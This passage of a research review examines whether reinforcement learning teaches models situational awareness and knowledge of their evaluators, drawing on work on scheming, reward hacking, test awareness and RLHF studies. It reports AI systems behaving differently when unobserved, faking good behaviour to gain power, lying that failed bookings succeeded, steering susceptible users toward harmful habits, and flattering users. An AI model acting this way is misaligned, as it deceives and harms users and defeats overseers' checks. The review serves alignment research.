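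### Ngo and colleagues: learning when knowledge is relevant

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann come closer to saying what RL adds to pretraining. They borrow Cotra's term *situational awareness* and define it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to one's own context and applying it when choosing actions. Ngo, who wrote the first version alone, notes there that the concept is closely related to Carlsmith's strategic awareness.

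1. Language models already know a lot about people and about machine learning, but do not use it reliably. (knowledge)
2. Using it earns more reward on many tasks, so training makes policies use it more consistently. (knowledge)
3. A policy that can recognize such facts as relevant can probably also recognize facts about how people score it. (knowledge)
4. Where the reward differs from what the designers wanted, a policy can use those facts to misbehave only when supervisors won't notice. (behavior)
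5. Policies tend to learn goals that go along with reward across many tasks, which may include making people believe that they behaved well. (motives)

The case for the second premise involves no deception. A policy that plans a project will do better if it includes only steps it can carry out, which requires knowing its own abilities. A policy that answers questions will give better-calibrated answers if it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. In both cases, pretraining can supply the facts about the policy, and reward teaches the policy to act on them.

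The step from there to facts about scoring is conjecture. The closest precedent Ngo and colleagues cite is digital organisms, small programs that evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted behavior during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. The paper also describes a simulated claw that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, but learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding it. The claw is an example of reward hacking but not of knowledge about people, since the same movement fooled them every time.

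Feedback would change a situationally aware policy's weights after an episode, as in all RL, but the policy would also respond during the episode to signs of how it will be scored. If supervisors punish misbehavior and then see less of it, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to be more careful about getting caught.

### Whether longer episodes add to the pressure

Neither Cotra nor Ngo and colleagues worked out how the pressure would change with the length of a task. Carlsmith came closer to the question in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. He first distinguishes what developers call an episode from the *incentivized episode*, which is how far ahead training directly pressures a model to look. In a training run from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months,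 because no update can depend on anything that happens later. But it can be longer than the developers think, for example when an outer round of selection favors agents that do well over several episodes, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Carlsmith then considers training in which each update depends on consequences up to a month later. He thinks this is somewhat more likely than training on short episodes to make the model care about what happens after an episode ends. His most concrete reason is that the model would be more used to reasoning about long-term consequences and would understand them better. His only other reason is an intuition, which he calls "very hazy" and does not know how to justify.

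Carlsmith says in a parenthesis that one could imagine arguing that longer episodes strengthen a model's incentive to understand its situation. He doesn't make the argument, because his report, *Scheming AIs*, already assumes models with situational awareness. The kind of task may matter as well as its length. *Scheming AIs* suggests that coding, for example, may not need situational awareness, and recommends exploring ways to avoid it.

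A company doesn't have time to train a model on many year-long attempts to make a profit. It could instead reward actions that an evaluator expects to be profitable, but then the reward depends on the evaluator's judgment, and the model may learn to satisfy the evaluator rather than make a profit. Carlsmith points out that this need not happen if the evaluator is good enough. An employee whose supervisor judges well and is hard to manipulate may do best by working for the company's profit without spending time thinking about the supervisor. If so, how much a long task rewards a model for thinking about its overseers depends on how well they judge.

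### Turner's objection and Cotra's reply

Alex Turner, who had written a doctorate on RL theory, objected in 2022 that people were misreading what reward does. In policy gradient methods, reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but does not automatically produce thoughts about reward. The policy gradient formula fits this description because the return scales the update, but the policy need not observe the return.

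Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is probably thinking about trash, cans and how to move its arm at that moment, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, as most people would expect a reward maximizer to do, because no thought about the button has ever led to reward. Similarly, if the room had blue walls whenever the robot earned reward, we wouldn't expect it to start pursuing blue walls. If the robot has come to care about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

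One answer is that training selects for high reward, so it will produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans do not mainly pursue that. Training that selects for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for earning reward.

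Another answer is that some RL algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. The proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and Turner points out that an agent that tried everything at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug, however rewarding, by never trying it.

Turner accepted that an agent could value reward. Some people seem to, and training would strengthen that motive in an agent that already acted for the sake of reward. Turner also conceded that training on very varied tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because reward may be the only thing those tasks have in common. The effect of pretraining, Turner said, still needed analysis. In 2025 Turner added that the original argument had overlooked how pretraining could make thoughts about reward available early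 in RL, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

Turner disputes that agents will come to value reward. Much of the claim about knowledge is unaffected, since the robot still has to learn about trash and an agent running a business still has to learn about its budget. His argument also casts doubt on the idea that agents will learn to reason about reward, because training can only reinforce such reasoning if it happens. But pretraining may supply that reasoning. The *Appendices* note that Alex would have read many papers about RL before its own RL began, and might start maximizing reward almost at once.

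In an online discussion of the scenario, Cotra replied to a version of this objection that the claim was about behavior. Training would favor the strategy of working out what earns the most reward over that of always doing the nice thing. A model might follow the first strategy because it valued reward, or because it wanted paperclips in the distant future and expected high scores to help, and Cotra was agnostic about which. Gradient descent would select for this strategy by strengthening whatever reasoning leads to more reward.

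This reply drops the claim that the model must value reward, but it still holds only if reasoning about reward helps the model earn more of it. In the same discussion, a skeptic argued that habits learned early, such as making people happy, would keep earning nearly all the available reward, so there would be little pressure to think about reward itself. Cotra disagreed, saying that in basically every complex episode a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often graders make mistakes that a model can notice and exploit. Researchers can measure this, and it varies with the task and the graders.

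### Predictions that evidence could check

Carlsmith gave about a 65% chance that systems combining advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness would be possible and affordable before 2070. His argument from usefulness would be much weaker if systems without strategic awareness could run businesses and research projects equally well.

Cotra predicted that if a model has an ability and reward favors using it, training will usually get the model to use it, including when the ability is reasoning about graders. The *Appendices* describe results that would change Cotra's mind. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and choose a reward that seems to favor using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects. They would then predict that the model will do some other specific thing, such as approach purple objects, and show that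 they were right. Cotra would want to see this many times in different domains, and expected it to be very hard.

Cotra also predicted that punishing a model for bad behavior would make it more patient, so that it avoided only the bad behavior humans might later discover. This is hard to check by watching the model, because an honest model and one that was only careful not to get caught would both pass more tests. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases in which they knew something that the model had good reason to think they didn't know.

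In a footnote to the first version of the paper by Ngo and colleagues, Ngo predicted that the best AI systems would from then on be able to explain, at some level of abstraction, how and why to manipulate people, and would eventually know how to do it in detail. The paper also predicted that future models would consistently use what they know about themselves when choosing actions. A model could fulfill the first prediction after pretraining alone, by repeating what people have written about manipulation. The second is closer to what RL should add. Researchers can test it by comparing checkpoints of the same model from before and after RL, as they did for reasoning about graders in 2025 and 2026.

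## 2023 to 2026: strategic knowledge from text, and what reinforcement learning adds

Models learn a lot about money and institutions by predicting text, before they receive any reward. They can learn about persuasion in the same way, because knowing how salespeople work helps predict a customer's reply to a sales email. They can also learn about AI, since the training text includes papers, code and social media posts about how developers train and test language models.

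### What models learn from text about themselves

A model could know a lot about language models without connecting any of it to itself. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story says that Pitt needs a daily medicine, the amnesiac won't look for it until he suspects that he is Pitt. They count a model as situationally aware only if it knows in technical detail how developers build models like it, can recognize which stage of that process it is in, and applies both to itself. They thought that pretrained models at the level of GPT-3 had this awareness only weakly, if at all.

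Their experiments tested one ingredient, acting on something the model has only read about. They wrote descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and trained GPT-3 further on the descriptions without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they asked it how Pangolin would answer a question, in a prompt that did not mention German. When the training text repeated each description word for word, GPT-3 did the described task at most 6% of the time, against 2% without the training, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it did the task 17% of the time, and larger models tended to do better. When the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, such as by the company behind it, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best model did so 9% of the time.

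Documents also contradict each other. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and for some of them the training text showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3's answers matched its descriptions for 92% of the remaining chatbots.

In 2024, Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Models further trained as assistants did better on it than the pretrained models they came from, but no better on general knowledge. This training usually mixes imitation of example answers with RL, so we can't tell from the comparison which one helped.

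Heidari and colleagues separated the stages better in August 2026 by following two Olmo 3 models through training. Their probe for test questions already worked after pretraining. It improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model still learns by predicting text, but from example conversations. After that, it stayed about the same. The directions it used at the three later stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical.

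The representation's effect on output kept changing in later training. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version, though in the smaller model it did not rise after fine-tuning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also had a bigger effect at each stage. So these models learned to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use by predicting text, and later training mainly changed how much that representation could affect what they wrote.

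Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, argued that predicting text rewards a model for understanding its own training. The world described in a model's training text includes that training, so a model that understands it has more chances to predict well. Cotra concluded that there is a "loss gradient" towards situational awareness, in addition to the push from reward.

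Berglund and colleagues were less sure and looked for specific cases where self-knowledge would help a model predict text. Suppose a paper in the training text says that the developers dropped any document that shared 2,000 tokens with another. A model that knows this can infer that a document matching an earlier one for 1,999 tokens must differ at the next. But a model could also learn the rule from many examples without understanding where it came from, and might always do so before it could infer the rule from the paper. Berglund and colleagues thought self-knowledge might help more with text written by similar models, which a model could predict by a kind of introspection. If these cases are typical, the loss gradient toward self-knowledge is small and favors knowledge of datasets over knowledge of graders.

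Text can also influence what a model does with power before the model receives any reward. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models that differed only in how much of their training text discussed AI. They then asked the models questions in which an AI assistant could take an action useful for many goals it might have, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose that action 45% of the time. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out chose it 31% of the time. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%.

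The effect carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, where the three rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. It also lasted through further training on conversations and on ranked pairs of answers. None of that training used long tasks with outcome rewards, so we don't know whether rewarding a model for, say, profit would weaken the effect.

### Reading compared with acting

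Pretraining and RL differ first in how they measure error. Pretraining scores a prediction against what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. If most shopkeepers wrongly believe that free delivery pays for itself, a model lowers its loss by predicting that they will recommend it. RL compares the result of an attempt with other results, so an agent that follows the bad advice will tend to earn less profit and learn to stop following it. RL corrects popular mistakes only where they lower the reward, and they don't lower it if the grader shares them.

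Text also describes budgets and auditors in general, not the $500 that this agent has or the person who will read its report. If the budget changes from episode to episode, RL can't store the amount in the weights either, so the agent has to find it out each time. Training can store the habit of checking and the rule that links the amount to a decision, which was the role of the weight on the budget in the earlier example. But if the grader stays the same throughout training, training can store that grader's preferences in the weights, even if the agent never reads about them.

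Acting also shows an agent the effects of its own choices, while text often shows only correlations. Suppose shops sell 40 units in a slow week and 100 in a busy one, half of all weeks are slow, and a discount adds 10 sales in either kind. If shopkeepers offer discounts in 90% of slow weeks and 10% of busy ones, sales will average 56 in weeks with a discount and 94 in weeks without. A model trained to predict sales from these records, without data on which weeks were slow, will correctly predict lower sales when there is a discount. An agent that offers discounts at random will average 80 sales with a discount and 70 without, so RL will reinforce discounts.

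The randomness in the agent's policy works like an experiment here. Text includes reports of experiments, and many textbooks explain this mistake, so a model trained on this text may avoid it. But there will rarely be a published experiment on the agent's own shop.

A model can also recall a fact when asked but fail to use it unprompted. Even the smallest models that Berglund and colleagues trained learned to recall the chatbots' descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them. RL closed this gap in one case. The researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model how Pangolin would review various films. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the review was, plus 10 if it was in German. The prompt did not mention German. After 500 updates, models that had first been trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of about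 9.2.

After this training, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. They had learned the idea from text, but rewarding it had made it a habit that no longer depended much on the fact it was based on.

The hidden bonus for German resembles a quirk of one particular grader, which usually isn't described in any text. The researchers also trained models that had read the same documents except those about Pangolin. In 50 runs, these models never discovered the bonus, and their reward leveled off at about 0.94, because a model has to try German to discover that it earns extra reward.

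Most graders have more ordinary quirks, such as a liking for bullet points. An agent can learn this without reading a description of it, because some of its reports will contain bullet points anyway and score higher. RL can thus teach the agent something about its grader that nobody has written down and that the agent may never put into words.

### Bits per episode

How fast an agent can learn such things depends partly on how much information its scores carry. If a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

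$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the attempts pass and about 0.08 bits when 1% do. At 1%, a pass is a big surprise and carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only about 0.014.

Toby Ord's 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the same ceiling. Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token and that the longest agent tasks take a million tokens. With those estimates, pretraining offers about 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning when half of the attempts succeed, and about 37 million times as much when 1% do. Ord puts the ratio on the order of a million, which is consistent with the 50% success rate.

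Longer tasks usually make this worse because success is rarer. If a task has 50 dependent steps and each goes right 90% of the time, about 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each result provides less than 0.05 bits of information on average. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) proved in *H1* that, in a simplified setting, the strength of the learning signal relative to noise is proportional to the success rate. In that setting, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if the model trains on the full task from the start, but only polynomially if developers start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves.

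Even a result that carries a full bit of information provides very little evidence about any single choice. Suppose an agent uses bullet points in half of its reports, and they raise its chance of passing from 50% to 60%. Each result carries nearly 1 bit in total, but only about 0.007 bits about the bullet points. An ideal observer would need about 1,400 episodes, on average, to favor "this grader likes bullet points" over "they make no difference" by 1,000 to 1.

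These numbers have limits, several of which Ord points out. They are upper bounds, and neither kind of training has to reach them. They weight every bit equally, although whether a task succeeded nearly always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters. Many long tasks also have more than two possible results. A final cash balance can carry more than 1 bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

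A few bits can also be enough if the model already has the right strategy and training only has to select it. Picking one strategy out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits in principle. A training run of 100,000 episodes, half of them successful, provides at most 100,000 bits, about as much as pretraining gets from 33,000 tokens, or a short book. That is far too little to teach a model how companies work from scratch, but it could be plenty for choosing among things the model can already do.

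Ord's best guess is that RL has worked so well regardless because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth. If so, an agent may learn a lot about the budgets and graders in its training tasks but transfer little of it to other work.

### Whether RL creates abilities or draws out existing ones

If reward mostly selects among behaviors the pretrained model already has, an RL-trained model should rarely solve problems that its pretrained version could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With one attempt, pass@$k$ measures how reliable a model is, while with hundreds it comes closer to showing whether the model can solve the problem at all.

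Researchers compared models with and without RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models without RL overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. During one RL training run, the first-attempt success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

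Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pretrained model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions.

If RL works like this in general, then the pretrained model would already do, now and then, whatever an agent learns to do about its budget or its reviewer. The claim about outcome rewards would still hold, since it concerns how agents condition their actions. This measure assigns the same ability to an agent that finds out what its reviewer reads in one attempt out of 256 and an agent that does so every time, though they behave very differently. Developers would benefit, because they could learn what RL might bring out by sampling from the pretrained model many times,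 and perhaps limit it by controlling the model's pretraining text.

Motwani and colleagues found a case where RL seems to do more. They linked school mathematics problems into chains, in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Their 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. They concluded that long chains need an extra skill, such as tracking intermediate values, which is more like tracking a budget than most mathematics is.

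They then trained the model on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. Success on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. The same amount of training on single problems left it below 4%, and training only on five-problem chains lowered it to about 1.5%. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the trained model still did better than the starting model when both had 128 attempts. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Success on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although geometry got slightly worse. The starting model had already been through some post-training, so its failures don't prove that the pretrained model lacked the skill.

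One way to test whether an ability is new is to control all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems of that length made the models more reliable, but did not let them solve more problems within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, increased the share of problems they could solve by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much harder. The conflicting results can therefore both be right, because they come from problems that differ in difficulty relative to what the model can already solve.

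The researchers also varied the story around the arithmetic, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, RL carried the skill over well, even to the hardest problems. If strategic knowledge behaved the same way, filtering most of it out of the training text would not keep it out of an agent, because RL could build on the remaining 1%. This extrapolates a long way from arithmetic in models with 100 million parameters, but it gives a reason to doubt that a partial filter would be enough.

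In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study individual decisions. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then ran RL on puzzles with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. On easy test puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. The test puzzles weren't in the training set, so what the model learned on other puzzles must have strengthened those wrong moves. An agent could similarly become more confident in a mistaken theory about its customers because the theory had worked elsewhere.

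Models that were better at predicting human games before RL also played better after it, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. In the larger models, RL raised success on the first attempt but did little to raise success within 16 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found.

GRPO changes the weights only if the attempts in a group differ in reward, so RL has trouble with problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by showing models a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, and then ran RL. On average, their method raised the share of test problems solved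 within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. As with the German film reviews, a little text put a strategy within the model's reach and reward made it reliable, so the new ability didn't come from RL alone.

Other evidence suggests that some basic skills have to come from pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models could handle the simplest case of combining two facts without writing out the reasoning only after training on a trillion tokens. The paper also found that teaching such operations later would take about as much training as pretraining. A model that can reason in writing may need this skill less, because it can write both facts down.

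None of these experiments involved an agent that must act to get information, and Yue and colleagues suggested that this might be what was missing. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a model that could search a small collection of documents. They trained one copy by RL and another to imitate expert solutions, using the same 200 problems. The most informative test used 100 questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, such as what nationality a film's director is. Within 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77, the RL-trained copy 81 and the copy trained by imitation 73.

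RL gained five questions over the original model and lost one, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger. RL solved nine questions that the imitator could not, and the imitator solved only one that RL could not, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. RL mainly improved how the agent used what it found, not what it searched for, by favoring strategies that the original model already had. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that RL has still largely not taken models past the limits of their pretraining, and attributes this to sparse rewards, the vast number of possible actions and models learning only from their own attempts.

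If RL creates abilities when tasks get harder step by step, developers can't rely on sampling the pretrained model to find out what an agent might learn. In the experiment with chained problems, training on chains of up to three raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which made the longer chains easier to learn from. Training on ever longer business tasks could similarly lead to methods of tracking money or people that no practical number of samples would have revealed. This remains a conjecture, particularly for overseers, because in all of these experiments a program compared the answer with a known solution, so the model had no one to persuade.

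## 2024 to 2026: training on approval, sales and votes

When the reward is a thumbs-up, a sale or a vote, it depends on a person's response, so an agent can increase it by modeling that person accurately. But a rise in approval is weak evidence that the agent has such a model. When all evaluators like the same thing, a fixed habit gets just as much reward, as in the earlier example of the two reviewers.

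One way to tell whether an agent uses a model of its evaluator or just has a generally pleasing style is to keep the task the same and change only the evaluator. A generally pleasing style will stay the same, but an agent that uses a model of its evaluator will change its behavior, as long as it can see some sign of who is judging and the evaluators reward different things. An experiment that hides who is judging therefore can't show that an agent adapts to individuals, even if the agent would adapt when it could tell them apart.

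Agreement complicates the test because a chatbot may follow a single rule, endorsing whatever opinion appears in the question, and still sound conservative to conservatives and socialist to socialists. A stricter test changes something about the person that the answer doesn't need to mention, such as a note about their character. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction between advertising, which has to appeal broadly, and persuasion that a model tailors to one person's psychology.

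### Convincing evaluators the model knows nothing about

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. Such training usually uses a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much.

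In the first task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. The second task was programming. A pilot study found that people mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

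They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers in three minutes each and ten students to judge programs in ten minutes each. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
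| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test, which would be a model of evaluators in general. The result could occur without this, because a program that handles simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. The model also had no information about who would judge its work. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, as would be expected if it had learned a style that convinces many people.

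In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the question task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut them to about 480. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

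The critics then repeated the training, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and added written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it probably doesn't fully explain the original result.

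The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the software truncated about 30% of the programming problems, but did not retrain on that task. Wen's team told them that judges in an earlier study had not seen the full passages either. The critics replied that those judges had other help. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Their rerun suggests that this incentive is much weaker when the grader can check the answer, because being right then earns more reward.

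### Telling susceptible users from others

A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, pointed out that chatbot users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves before they give a rating.

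The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

In the first experiments, every user was easy to exploit. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book flights, hotels or tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. It didn't need to tell users apart, since none of them could see the failure.

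A second setting, modeled on therapy, did require the model to tell users apart. Users described problems such as gambling or drug use, and the model received notes on their background. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded encouragement to carry on. The notes portrayed the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. It also gave different advice when two prompts differed only in the user's character traits, which by the test above means it was conditioning on its evaluator.

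Such a small group can have this effect because selecting conversations by rank can magnify its influence. If encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points, singling out 2% of users for it raises the average rating by only 0.1 points. But if those users gave the highest ratings of all, they could supply up to 32% of the good examples when a developer keeps the top sixteenth of conversations.

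The word "gullible" might have made it obvious which users to exploit, since a model can learn from text that gullible people accept bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues in experiments where half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.

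Ordinary text would not lead a model to expect that people who like red will reward encouragement to gamble, so the model must have learned the link from the reward. This is one of the clearest cases of RL teaching a fact about evaluators that pretraining could not have supplied. But a model could pass the test using only a rule that connects red to encouragement, without any understanding of gullible people, so a "model of the evaluator" may contain very little.

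In another version, gameable users and other users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. An agent facing an unfamiliar reviewer would similarly have to judge the reviewer from their replies, and would sometimes misjudge them.

Standard tests did not reveal the targeting. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), because those tests don't contain the cues that set off the behavior. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying that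 bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore shows that reward can teach a model to distinguish evaluators, but it provides little evidence about whether longer tasks strengthen the effect. The users were also simulated, and the researchers had given the two groups opposite preferences.

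### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Companies and campaigns care more about total sales or votes than about any one person's response. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rewards based on a group's combined choices. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, chose between them. The basic method then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred.

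A second method also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people had written about the two versions. This comes close to training a model of the audience directly, but the prediction formula doesn't include the person's life story, so the model could learn what reactions a message tends to provoke but not who would have which reaction.

The extra training helped only a little. Both methods won about 53.2% of sales contests against the original models on average. The second method did slightly better than the basic one in elections (54.0% versus 53.3%) and on social media (55.0% versus 54.1%). El and Zou caution that some of the gain may come from matching the simulated audience's writing style.

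Harmful content generally increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o, acting as a checker, flagged more of it in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but that was only about five more pitches in 1,024. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts, however, fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

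El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions by the original Llama and by the version trained with the second method. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. Since the model had never encountered these people, its advantage must have come from something that appeals to many readers.

El and Zou then repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly, though some of these differences are within the variation between runs of the checker. So what a model learns can depend on its audience. But training stored each audience's average taste in the weights of a separate model, so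 neither model had to recognize whom it was addressing.

Bargaining gives an agent a more direct reason to adapt, because it sees the other side's offers before making its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models tested and trained as bargaining agents used strategic deception, and warns that agents trained by companies to maximize financial gain could do the same.

### Chatbots and advertisements with real users

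On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

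Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, so it released the update. The trial couldn't have caught the problem easily, because it partly measured the same approval that the update had rewarded. In the two days after the release, the company saw from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

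The episode shows that rewarding approval can change a widely used product, but it does not show that GPT-4o had learned to model individual users. ChatGPT's memory feature gave the model information about users, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. However, OpenAI had no evidence that this effect was broad, and it did not report comparing the model's behavior across users. A general tendency to agree would explain most of the behavior OpenAI described. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some sycophantic behavior increases after training on human preferences, possibly because the preference data favor agreement.

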